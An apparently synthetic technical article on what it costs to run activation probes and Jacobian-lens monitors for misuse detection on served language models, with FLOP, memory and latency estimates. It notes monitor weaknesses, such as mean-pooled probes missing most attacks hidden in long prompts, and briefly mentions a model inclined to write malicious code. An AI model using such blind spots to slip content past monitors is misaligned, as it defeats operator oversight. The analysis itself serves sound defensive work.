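# The cost of running activation-based monitors on language models in production

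## What an activation monitor does and where its costs arise

Companies that serve large language models to the public check the traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One way is to have a second language model read and classify each conversation. An activation monitor instead computes a score from the activations, or hidden states, of the model that is answering the user. These are the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the answer, run a stronger classifier on the conversation or send it to a human reviewer.

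*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy activation monitors on Gemini, its main language model. Interest in these monitors is mostly due to their low cost. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how they behave under real serving conditions, says "their appeal is cost". How much of that cost advantage remains in production depends on what happens to a hidden state after the model has computed it.

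### How a model serves a request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters of English each. For every token, the model looks up a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and transforms the result. A layer's output for one token is called the hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

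Llama-3.3-70B, for example, is an open-weight model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters, or weights. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 80 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the weights fill about 140 GB. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 70 billion multiply-adds, or 140 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs), per token.

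Serving has two phases. In prefill the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode it generates the rest one token at a time, and each new token needs its own forward pass. Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, from every earlier token at every layer, and the serving software keeps these in accelerator memory so that it need not recompute them. This store is the KV cache. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a textbook chapter, gives its size as

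2 × bytes per number × head dimension × key-value heads × layers × tokens.

With 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, the Llama-shaped model's key-value cache takes 2 × 2 × 128 × 8 × 80 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 0.33 MB. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives faster inference and a smaller cache as the reasons for using so few key-value heads. With prefix caching, if a new prompt opens with text that the software has already processed, such as a standing set of instructions, the software can reuse the stored keys and values and skip the forward pass for that text. The skipped tokens then produce no new hidden states for a monitor to read.

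Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode, because each decode step has to read all 140 GB of weights plus the KV cache to produce one token per request. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a GPU's arithmetic units are over 90% idle during a decode step when the target is 100 ms per token. The software that runs the model, a serving engine such as vLLM, therefore batches requests so that one read of the weights serves many users. But each extra request adds its own KV cache, and when memory runs short, the engine has to limit the batch or remove requests from it, as *Stream2LLM* (2026) explains. A monitor that adds some multiplications during decode therefore uses spare arithmetic capacity, while one that copies and stores data competes for scarce memory capacity and bandwidth.

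Operators track two latencies. Time to first token is the time from sending a request to receiving the first output token. Time per output token is the average gap between consecutive output tokens, which for an answer of n tokens is the time between the first and last arrivals divided by n − 1. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical production targets for the first token of 500 ms to 2 s in chat and below 200 ms in coding and voice, and a target of 50–100 ms for each later token.

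Definitions of time to first token differ. *DistServe* (2024), a paper on serving-engine design, equates it with the duration of prefill, whereas *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) includes the wait before the engine admits the request. The wider definition is better for monitors because a monitor that uses up capacity lengthens the queue for everybody, including users whose requests it never touches. *DistServe* also defines goodput, which can be used to estimate what such slowdowns cost. Goodput is the highest request rate per GPU at which a set share of requests, say 90%, meets both latency targets. If a monitor lowers goodput by 5%, the operator needs about 5% more GPUs for the same traffic.

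### The claim that probes are almost free

A text monitor is a separate language model that reads the conversation, so it has its own weights and runs its own forward pass over every token. Kramár and colleagues warn that this could double the cost of serving if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. A smaller monitor costs less, but the added cost is still noticeable. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the example of filtering for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raises inference costs by about 25%. A separate monitor also uses more GPU memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured peak GPU memory for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at 6.5–7.0 GB when the classifier read the serving model's own hidden states and 8.0–22.8 GB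 with a separate guard model.

The usual activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. Some newer monitors instead use a Jacobian lens, a fixed matrix that maps a hidden state to the words it makes the model more likely to say. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B that performed comparably to medium-sized text monitors with about a millionth of the compute. They treat the activations as available "at no additional computational cost". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the marginal cost of a probe "effectively zero". A linear probe that reads L layers of width d needs 2Ld FLOPs per token. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, that is 1.3 million FLOPs, about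 0.001% of the forward pass.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a measured time of 0.69 ms to extract and score the hidden states of one token from Llama-3.3-70B. It calls the method "essentially free at inference time" because this is less than 1% of the work. That percentage depends on the prompt. The paper gives 10–100 ms as a typical prefill time, and 0.69 ms is less than 1% of it only when prefill takes more than about 70 ms.

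All of this is correct for the probe itself, but it omits the cost of getting hidden states to the probe and of everything that happens after the probe produces a score. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the first omission in their conclusion, where they list free activations as an assumption. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also states openly that it treats hidden states as a by-product of generation and counts only the probe's operations. That rule fails in one case in the same paper, where the probes had to judge text from a different model. The researchers ran that text through a 32-billion-parameter model to obtain hidden states, and the extra forward pass cancelled the saving.

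Even without such a replay, an operator has to capture hidden states by copying them out of the forward pass, because the engine overwrites them almost at once. This is also why *How To Scale Your Model* can call their memory footprint during inference negligible. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how naive ways of capturing them force the engine off its fastest execution paths. The paper's own tool, built to avoid this, still adds about 6% overhead in moderate online serving. The copy also occupies memory that KV caches could use. If the probe runs on another machine, the copy has to cross a link of limited bandwidth, and when data arrives faster than the link can carry it, either the engine stalls or the monitor misses some requests.

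Storing hidden states takes far more space than storing text. One layer's hidden state takes 16,384 bytes per token (8,192 values at 2 bytes each), compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text. All 80 layers take 1.31 MB per token, four times the size of the KV cache for that token. A 2,000-token conversation takes 8 KB as text, 33 MB as hidden states from one layer, and 2.6 GB as hidden states from all layers. Because hidden states derive from what a user wrote, whoever stores them also has a duty to protect them.

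Monitors also require work before deployment. A probe is trained on one model's hidden states, so updating the model means collecting new hidden states and retraining the probe. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at a few dollars of API usage and several GPU-hours per model, which is a small expense. Long prompts can make it much larger. When Kramár and colleagues trained on prompts of up to a million tokens, the training cost was 22 times that for short prompts. Finally, each mistake the probe makes adds a cost.

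### A ledger of costs

These items grow with different things, and a single overhead percentage hides that. Over some period, say a month, the total is

C = F + (c_token × T) + (c_request × R) + (c_alarm × A),

where F is the fixed cost, T the number of tokens that the monitor reads, R the number of requests, A the number of alarms, and each c the cost of one more unit.

| Cost | What it contains | Who pays |
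|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Labelled data, training, threshold setting, engineering; again in part at each model update | Staff, accelerator capacity |
| Per token | Capturing, scoring, moving and storing hidden states | Accelerator capacity, storage; users, through time per output token |
| Per request | Combining token scores, checking the prompt before the answer starts, logging the verdict | Users, through time to first token; accelerator capacity |
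| Per alarm | A second classifier, human review, blocked answers | Accelerator capacity, staff, users with legitimate requests |

The "almost free" claim covers only the scoring of tokens, which is one part of one row. A test by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gives a sense of the last row. They ran their system on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, so its verdicts did not reach users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a text monitor, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 runs of the text monitor and 500 refusals. If a person spent five minutes on each refusal (an assumed figure), the review would take about 42 hours. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that any claim about an alarm policy has to declare the review burden and the loss from wrong interventions, but did not measure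 either. Published figures for them are much harder to find than figures for FLOPs.

### Four choices that move the total

The amount of data to capture grows with the number of layers the monitor reads. McKenzie and colleagues read one layer, layer 31 of 80, and Kramár and colleagues also use a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues read every layer, because their probes stopped fewer attacks when they read fewer layers. On the Llama-shaped model, reading one layer produces 16 KB per token and reading all of them produces 1.31 MB. The extra data matters most when the hidden states leave the accelerator. A linear probe over all layers is a sum of one product per layer, so code on the accelerator can add each layer's share during the forward pass and send out a single number at the end.

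The choice of tokens similarly affects how much work a monitor does. A probe on the last token of the prompt reads one position per request, however long the prompt is. Reading the whole prompt takes far more work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues restricted themselves to prompts partly because input makes up the vast majority of what a model processes. Reading the answer as well catches harm that only shows once the model starts to write, but it also makes verdicts harder to reproduce. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that small numerical differences between serving configurations were harmless on prompts, but during generation they can change the text the model writes, and therefore the verdict.

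How often the monitor gives a verdict hardly affects compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues update a running average at every token, carrying only a single number from one token to the next. Frequent verdicts do add to alarm costs, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check on a harmless task has a false-alarm probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, Gao calculates a chance of 22.6% after 5 checks, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Scores on neighbouring tokens are surely correlated, so the chance grows more slowly for a token-by-token monitor, but an operator who tunes the threshold on single checks will still underestimate the alarms per task. The relevant rate is per request or task, the unit on which somebody pays for an alarm.

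The last choice is whether the monitor must finish before the answer goes out. A blocking monitor holds back output until it has finished scoring. A check on the prompt adds its running time to the time to first token, and a check on each token before release adds to the time per output token. Holding the whole answer until the end causes a much longer delay. At 50 ms per token, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds to generate, and the user would see nothing until then. Probes have an advantage in token-by-token blocking because, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out, their scores can be produced while the model is sampling, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass of its own. The advantage is smaller for checks on the prompt. A small text monitor can run in parallel with prefill and need not delay the first token, while a probe that appends a question to the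 prompt and reads the hidden state there adds work for the main model.

An after-the-fact monitor runs after the answer is delivered, or alongside it, without directly delaying it. It can also run later, when the accelerators are less busy, but this requires either storing the hidden states or rerunning the text through the model to recompute them. The monitor cannot block the answer it judges and can only lead to a review or an account restriction. For an agent, a model that acts through tools, the verdict must arrive before an action, such as sending an email, to prevent it.

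Blocking also lowers the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate. At a rate of 1%, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and their best text monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They consider much higher rates acceptable where a false positive only triggers a further check, and their probes catch substantially more at rates of 20–40%. At 20%, though, one in five harmless conversations goes on to the second check, and those checks can easily cost more in total than running the probe.

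## The computation of a probe score

A probe turns the hidden states of a conversation into one number by scoring each token's hidden state and then combining the scores, for example by averaging them. Scoring takes nearly all the arithmetic. How the scores are combined determines how much the monitor has to store between tokens, which matters in decode. The counts below are in multiply-adds for the Llama-shaped model, whose forward pass takes about 70 billion per token.

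### Linear probes

A linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the hidden state. The score of token t, with hidden state h_t, is

s_t = w · h_t,

so the probe multiplies 8,192 numbers by 8,192 weights and adds up the products. That is 8,192 multiply-adds, and the forward pass costs about 8.5 million times as much.

With mean pooling, the probe's output is the average of s_1 to s_n. As tokens arrive, the monitor keeps a running total and a token count, and can discard each hidden state after scoring it. Averaging dilutes the scores of a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 100 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt are harmful, their scores carry a thousandth of the weight in the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that, in its tests, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside long prompts.

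Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore train the probe on means but use an exponential moving average when they run it:

E_t = α s_t + (1 − α) E_{t−1}, with E_0 = 0 and α = 0.5.

The final score is the highest E_t so far. This adds two multiplications and a comparison per token, and the monitor stores only the current average and the maximum. At α = 0.5, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so a short passage that is harmful, or only looks harmful, can raise the score however long the prompt is. When Kramár and colleagues tried this method, the share of long-prompt attacks it missed fell to 1.7%, but the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. They averaged raw scores, whereas Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first map each score to between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of any single token.

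### Probes with a small neural network

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe passes the hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it. Kramár and colleagues use two layers of width 100. The score is

s_t = c · ReLU(B ReLU(A h_t)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, A is a 100 × 8,192 matrix, B is 100 × 100 and c has 100 entries. The count is 819,200 + 10,000 + 100 = 829,300 multiply-adds, about a hundred times that of a linear probe and 1/84,000 of a forward pass. The first matrix accounts for almost all of it, so the cost is close to proportional to the width of the first layer.

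The monitor can also average the hidden states first and run the network once on the average. Each token then needs only 8,192 additions, but the monitor has to keep 8,192 running sums, and each score takes 829,300 multiply-adds. This method therefore suits one score per request better than one per token. Because ReLU is nonlinear, averaging before the network gives a different score from averaging after it, and a probe trained for one order may not work with the other.

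### Attention probes on a stream

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. Each of its heads has two learned vectors, a query q and a value v. Writing y_t for the token's hidden state, or for the output of an MLP applied to it, the head computes a relevance r_t = q · y_t and a value u_t = v · y_t. Its output after n tokens is a weighted average, in which the weights are a softmax over the relevances:

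A_n = (e^{r_1} u_1 + … + e^{r_n} u_n) / (e^{r_1} + … + e^{r_n}).

A probe with several heads adds up their outputs. McKenzie and colleagues apply one head directly to the hidden state, which takes two dot products, or 16,384 multiply-adds. Ten such heads would take 163,840. Kramár and colleagues put a shared MLP before the heads, so each head works on only 100 numbers. Their ten heads add 2,000 multiply-adds to the MLP's 829,200.

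A new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, but the monitor doesn't have to recompute the softmax, because the output is a ratio of two sums. The monitor can keep both sums, add e^{r} u to the numerator and e^{r} to the denominator when a token arrives, and divide. For a 1,000-token answer, this takes 1,000 terms per head, while recomputing the softmax at every token would take 500,500. For example, suppose the denominator and the output are both 1, and a token arrives with e^{r} = 3 and u = 5. The numerator becomes 1 + 15 = 16, the denominator becomes 1 + 3 = 4, and the new output is 16/4 = 4.

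The exponentials can overflow, in the common fp16 number format as soon as r exceeds about 11. Kramár and colleagues therefore give an equivalent update that stores the output A and the logarithm ℓ of the denominator:

m = max(ℓ_n, r_{n+1})

ℓ_{n+1} = m + log(e^{ℓ_n − m} + e^{r_{n+1} − m})

β = e^{r_{n+1} − ℓ_{n+1}}

A_{n+1} = A_n + β (u_{n+1} − A_n).

Subtracting m keeps every exponent at or below zero. The last line computes a moving average whose rate β depends on how relevant the new token is. Ten heads need 20 stored numbers, however long the conversation is.

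An attention probe doesn't need a KV cache because its query is fixed once training ends. The model's own attention needs one because each new token brings a new query. A probe with several layers of attention would also need a cache.

### Maxima and windows

Softmax weights do not fully prevent dilution. The ordinary attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of long-prompt attacks. Their MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It takes each head's highest u_t in the conversation and adds these maxima together. Each head stores one number, its highest u_t so far. When a token arrives, the monitor computes the token's u_t for each head with one dot product, compares it with the stored maximum and keeps the larger.

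A MultiMax score cannot fall as the conversation continues, so the monitor could stop scoring once the score crosses the threshold. The drawback is more false alarms. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long-prompt attacks but raised alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average over the latest ten tokens, repeats this at each new token, and takes the highest average as the score. The full softmax denominator cancels in each average, so the monitor needs only e^{r} and u for each token in the window. With ten heads, it stores 200 numbers plus the maxima, and each new token's values overwrite the oldest. Recomputing the window sums takes about 200 operations per token. The probe missed 3.0% of long-prompt attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

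| Probe on the Llama-shaped model | Multiply-adds per token | Fraction of a forward pass | Numbers kept between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 8,192 | 1 / 8.5 million | 2 |
| Linear, moving average | 8,194 | 1 / 8.5 million | 2 |
| MLP of width 100, mean | 829,300 | 1 / 84,000 | 2 |
| Attention, one head, no MLP | 16,384 | 1 / 4.3 million | 2 |
| Attention, MLP and ten heads | 831,200 | 1 / 84,000 | 20 |
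| MultiMax, MLP and ten heads | 830,200 | 1 / 84,000 | 10 |
| Rolling-window attention, MLP and ten heads | about 831,400 | 1 / 84,000 | about 210 |

An operator will usually want several probes, such as one for each of ten kinds of misuse, spread over three layers. If each probe is linear and reads one layer, the ten take 81,920 multiply-adds per token. If each reads all three layers, they take 245,760, which is still less than one MLP probe. Ten MLP probes that each read one layer take 8.3 million in total, or 0.012% of a forward pass. Adding probes hardly affects the work of capturing hidden states, because three layers produce 49 KB per token whether one probe reads them or ten.

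### Retraining the final layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a monitor that falls between a probe and a separate model. It runs the hidden states that enter the main model's last layer through a copy of that layer retrained for classification, while the original layer still produces the answer. The researchers append a question about harmfulness to the prompt and train the copy to complete it with "harmful" or "not".

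If a model has L layers of equal size, retraining the last k of them adds k/L of a forward pass. For one layer out of 80 that is 1.25%, or about 0.9 billion multiply-adds per token, as much as 100,000 linear probes. The appended question adds a second term, because its tokens have to go through the main model as well. With m extra tokens on a prompt of n tokens, the overhead is roughly

k/L + m/n.

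Appending a 30-token question to a 1,000-token prompt adds 3% to the computation, and running one retrained layer adds 1.25%, for a total of 4.25%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues list the same figures, 3% for a probe with an appended question and 4.25% with one retrained layer, and mark the second as illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential. For prompts shorter than 2,400 tokens, a 30-token question adds more computation than the retrained layer.

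A careful implementation could greatly reduce the compute used by the retrained layer itself. Only the last token's output affects the monitor's score, so for earlier tokens the layer only has to compute keys and values. With 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, that takes 2 × 1,024 × 8,192, or about 17 million multiply-adds per token. But the monitor then has to store those keys and values for the whole prompt, which none of the probes above require. Retraining more layers does not seem worth the extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear improvement over one, which already performed about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 25%.

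Their list also puts a simple probe at 0.1% of the main model's compute, another illustrative figure. On the Llama-shaped model, that would be enough compute to run more than 8,000 linear probes.

### How the published savings ratios are computed

McKenzie and colleagues claim savings of six orders of magnitude. Their numerator is the text monitor's FLOPs for a text of S tokens, which for Llama models is

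S × (2N + 2 × layers × width × S),

where N is the number of parameters. The second term covers attention, and they drop it because their texts have at most 4,000 tokens. At that length it would add about 4% for the 70-billion-parameter model. It grows with the length of the text, and at around 107,000 tokens it equals the first term, so the formula without it understates the savings on very long prompts.

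The paper counts 2 × 8,192 FLOPs per token for the attention probe. The ratio of a text monitor's FLOPs to the probe's is about 120,000 for a monitor with 1 billion parameters, 1.0 million for 8 billion, 1.5 million for 12 billion and 8.5 million for 70 billion. "Six orders of magnitude" therefore describes the medium-sized monitors, which the probes roughly matched in accuracy. The formula for text monitors counts a multiply-add as two FLOPs, but the figure for the probe, which computes two dot products of length 8,192, appears to count it as one. Correcting this would halve every ratio but would not change the conclusion.

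The compute a probe needs depends mainly on whether the hidden states are already available. *When Do Model Internals Help?* treats them as free and reports that a 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs about 760,000 times as many FLOPs as a rolling probe on a 32-billion-parameter model. That implies about 10,500 FLOPs per token for the probe, or one dot product with a vector of about 5,000 numbers. If the operator has to replay the text through the larger model to get the hidden states, the probe needs about eight times as many FLOPs as the text monitor.

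Kramár and colleagues claim a cost "over 10,000×" lower than that of language models. They describe the language model's cost as the price of calling it through an API, excluding the tokens it generates for reasoning before it answers, and they do not derive the probe's cost. Counting multiply-adds can give a similar ratio, since an 8-billion-parameter text monitor needs about 9,600 times as many as the rolling-window probe in the table. This ratio is about a hundred times smaller than McKenzie and colleagues' ratio for a monitor of the same size, because the MLP increases the probe's multiply-adds about 50 times and consistent counting accounts for the other factor of two.

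This may well be a coincidence. Kramár and colleagues say the three probes they compare cost almost the same, but one appears to be a linear probe with a moving average, which needs only a hundredth of the arithmetic of the rolling-window probe. Their cost measure is therefore probably not a count of multiply-adds. The claim is believable as a rough estimate, but an operator cannot use it to work out the cost of a different probe.

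### From arithmetic to latency

If time were proportional to arithmetic, a linear probe would add about 6 nanoseconds to a 50 ms decode step. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports 0.69 ms for extraction and scoring, which is more than 100,000 times as long. By the same estimate, even linear probes on all 80 layers would take only about half a microsecond.

A probe can take longer to run than its amount of arithmetic suggests, partly because a GPU takes a certain time to start any operation, however small. A probe made of many small steps, such as exponentials, comparisons and buffer updates, incurs this delay at each step unless a programmer fuses them into one operation. Without fusion, the 200 operations that maintain a rolling window can take as long as the 829,200 multiply-adds of the MLP. Memory bandwidth also limits the speed of a linear probe, which performs only one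 multiply-add for every two bytes of hidden state it reads. The probe runs more efficiently during prefill, because the hidden states of many tokens are available together and the GPU can score them in a single matrix multiplication.

Latency also depends on when the computation can start. A probe on layer 31 of 80 can start while 49 layers are still to run and can finish before the model has produced the token, whereas a retrained final layer cannot start until layer 79 has finished.

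## What Jacobian-based monitors add

Unlike a probe, a Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, because its weights come from the model's own derivatives. Its output is a ranked list of words that a person can read. Ranking the whole vocabulary takes about 136,000 times as much arithmetic per layer as running a linear probe. Whether a lens takes too much compute depends mostly on how many words, layers and tokens the monitor scores.

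### The lens formula

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for a function with several inputs and several outputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. For example, the function that turns (a, b) into (a², ab) has a Jacobian with rows (6, 0) and (2, 3) at a = 3 and b = 2, so raising a by 0.01 raises the outputs by about 0.06 and 0.02.

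The layers above layer ℓ are also a function of this kind. In the Llama-shaped model they turn the 8,192 numbers of a hidden state at layer ℓ into the 8,192 numbers of the final hidden state, so their Jacobian has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Its entries depend on the text the model is processing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, average the Jacobian over 1,000 text samples to get one fixed matrix per layer:

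J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over samples, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The average includes t′ later than t because a token's hidden state also affects what the model writes after later tokens. The Jacobian lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h)).

The product J_ℓ h estimates the effect of the hidden state h on the final hidden state. The function norm is the model's own final normalisation, which in Llama models divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. W is the unembedding matrix, which the model already uses to pick the next token. It has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, which the softmax turns into a probability.

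The top-ranked words are the ones that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. They don't have to appear in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at a range of layers. In a model that tended to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

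### Fixed matrices and fresh derivatives

With a fixed lens, the operator does all the differentiation before deployment, and the monitor only has to multiply. But the lens is an average, so it may fit a particular request badly. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. They show that averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady over later tokens and similar across contexts. They give the example of a prompt that declares "today is opposite day", which changes how the model has to process everything else. A fixed lens could easily mislead on such a prompt. However, Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, because they want to know what the model is generally ready to say rather than how one prompt uses a concept.

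A monitor could instead compute derivatives afresh for each request, but the full matrix would take too much computation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a method for tracing a prediction back to input tokens, would need one backward pass per hidden dimension to build it, or 8,192 passes for the Llama-shaped model. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input and gives the derivatives of one chosen combination of outputs. In practice, one pass is often enough to measure how strongly each input token influenced the result. Gradient-based detectors also use one backward pass per request. They run the model on the request, differentiate a chosen output, and classify the request by the gradients.

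A Jacobian-vector product instead gives how the final hidden state would move if the hidden state at layer ℓ moved in a given direction. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) compute such products, without building the matrix, to study which facts about a country or person a hidden state already contains. Each product takes a small, constant number of forward and backward passes, whereas the matrix takes thousands of backward passes for every reference text. Avoiding the matrix is sensible for a research study with a limited number of inputs. But if a product takes two backward passes, then after about 4,000 hidden states on the Llama-shaped model, or one long conversation, the products will have taken more backward passes than building the matrix for one reference text.

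Serving engines are badly suited to backward passes. The chain rule requires intermediate results from every layer. Training software saves these during the forward pass, but serving engines do not. Even if an engine kept the hidden states of all 80 layers, it would still have to recompute the intermediate results inside each layer. Engines also use fused attention kernels, which are GPU programs that compare queries with keys, apply the softmax and sum the values in one operation, without writing the attention weights to memory. A backward pass needs a matching kernel to compute the derivatives. Training libraries include one, but the serving kernels that read a KV cache generally support only the forward pass.

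An operator who wants fresh derivatives therefore needs to run a second copy of the model in training software. That copy has to process the text again before it can run a backward pass. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's cost analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a backward pass through GPT-2-medium, a small older model, used 0.95 times the FLOPs of a forward pass and took 1.3 times as long. At that FLOP ratio, the second copy does almost two forward passes of computation per token, compared with about one for a text monitor as large as the main model.

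The engine can approximate a Jacobian-vector product without a backward pass by rerunning the upper layers with the hidden state shifted slightly, then dividing the change in the result by the size of the shift. For each token, rerunning from layer 31 of 80 takes 61% as much compute as a full forward pass. Rounding to 16 bits can mask the effect of a small shift.

Computing fresh derivatives only after an alarm takes less compute. Doing so for the 5.5% of traffic that the probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues escalated would add about 11% to the compute needed to process all the text. Doing so only for the 0.05% that their whole system would have refused would add 0.1%. A reviewer could use the derivatives to see which parts of a prompt had influenced the model most.

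### Reading the whole vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues call the fixed lens "cheap to compute (a single matrix multiplication per layer...)". That multiplication, J_ℓ h, takes 8,192², or 67 million, multiply-adds on the Llama-shaped model, about 0.1% of a forward pass. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix takes another 128,256 × 8,192, or 1.05 billion. A full readout of one token at one layer therefore takes about 1.1 billion multiply-adds, or 1.6% of a forward pass, and 94% of them come from the unembedding step.

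The total compute depends on how many layers the monitor reads. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it just predicted the next token. The useful band ran from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. If the same band applies to the Llama-shaped model, it contains 43 layers, and reading all of them at every token takes 48 billion multiply-adds, or 69% of a forward pass. This is more compute than many text monitors use. Reading every layer in the band may be unnecessary, because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, of which about 14 fall within the band. Reading 14 layers takes 22% of a forward pass.

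These shares are larger on small models. *Anthropic's J-Lens* puts a full readout of one layer of GPT-2-medium at 17% of a forward pass, although the formula printed in the post omits a factor of two and gives half that. GPT-2-medium has only 24 layers, and its vocabulary is 49 times its hidden size, compared with 16 times for the Llama shape. The post estimates about 45% for reading 24 layers of a model with Llama's dimensions, fairly close to the 38% from the count above.

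The share of arithmetic is a good guide to the slowdown in prefill but not in decode, where memory bandwidth is the limit. A decode step that reads 43 layers has to fetch 43 lens matrices, or 5.8 GB, on top of the model's 140 GB of weights. The engine already fetches the unembedding matrix to pick the next token, so a careful implementation could use it for all 43 readouts at once. Memory traffic would then grow by about 4% (ignoring the KV cache), while arithmetic would grow by 69%. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that full readouts took much less time than their share of the FLOPs suggests. However, the test served one request at a time, which left the GPU mostly idle, and larger batches would leave less spare arithmetic capacity.

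At 16 bits per number, one lens matrix takes 8,192² × 2 bytes, or 134 MB. A set for all 80 layers takes 10.7 GB, as much memory as the KV cache of about 33,000 tokens. Compressing them looks unpromising. A common method replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones, which saves space only if the inner dimension is less than half the original size. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that keeping 90% of the variance on GPT-2-medium took 562 to 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the two thinner matrices would take more space than the original, though larger models may differ.

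The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state, as if J_ℓ were the identity, so it needs no Jacobian matrices. Gurnee and colleagues find it less reliable, especially in earlier layers, but it recovers much of the same content in later ones. It saves memory but hardly any compute, because projecting onto the vocabulary still accounts for nearly all the work.

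### Watching a short list of words

A misuse monitor has no need to score most of the vocabulary. Until the normalisation, every step of the lens is a linear operation, so an operator can combine the lens matrix with the unembedding row u_c of a watched word c in advance:

w_c = J_ℓᵀ u_c, and score(c) = w_c · h.

Scoring one word then takes 8,192 multiply-adds per layer, the same as a linear probe. Scoring a list of 1,000 words takes 8.2 million per layer, which is 0.012% of a forward pass, or 0.5% for all 43 layers in the band. The monitor also stores 1,000 vectors per layer (16 MB) on the accelerator instead of the lens matrix. With more than 8,192 words, the vectors would take more space than the matrix they replace.

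Precomputing the rows for the whole vocabulary would be a mistake, because they would take 2.1 GB per layer, or 168 GB for 80 layers. That is more than the model itself takes, and it would save only 6% of the arithmetic.

The final normalisation complicates this shortcut. Its learned gains are fixed, so the operator can multiply them into u_c beforehand. But it also divides by the root mean square of J_ℓ h, and computing that exactly takes the full 67 million multiply-adds, eight times as many as scoring the 1,000 words. Skipping the division doesn't change how the watched words rank at one token and layer, because all their scores would be divided by the same number. It does affect comparisons between tokens, which matter when a monitor applies one threshold to every token.

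Cosine similarity can substitute for the normalised lens score. It divides the raw score by the lengths of w_c and h, and computing the length of h takes only another 8,192 multiply-adds per layer. Gurnee and colleagues use either cosine similarity or the raw score when they test for a single concept. Cosine similarity differs from the normalised lens score, so the operator has to choose the threshold using cosine similarities from the start. A threshold on raw scores may not carry over from one lens to another, because the formula for J_ℓ averages over later positions, whereas the official code, *jacobian-lens*, sums over them. This mainly changes the scale of the matrix, which normalisation removes.

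| Readout on the Llama-shaped model | Multiply-adds per token | Share of a forward pass | Lens weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, 1 layer | 1.1 billion | 1.6% | 134 MB |
| All words, 14 layers | 15.6 billion | 22% | 1.9 GB |
| All words, 43 layers | 48 billion | 69% | 5.8 GB |
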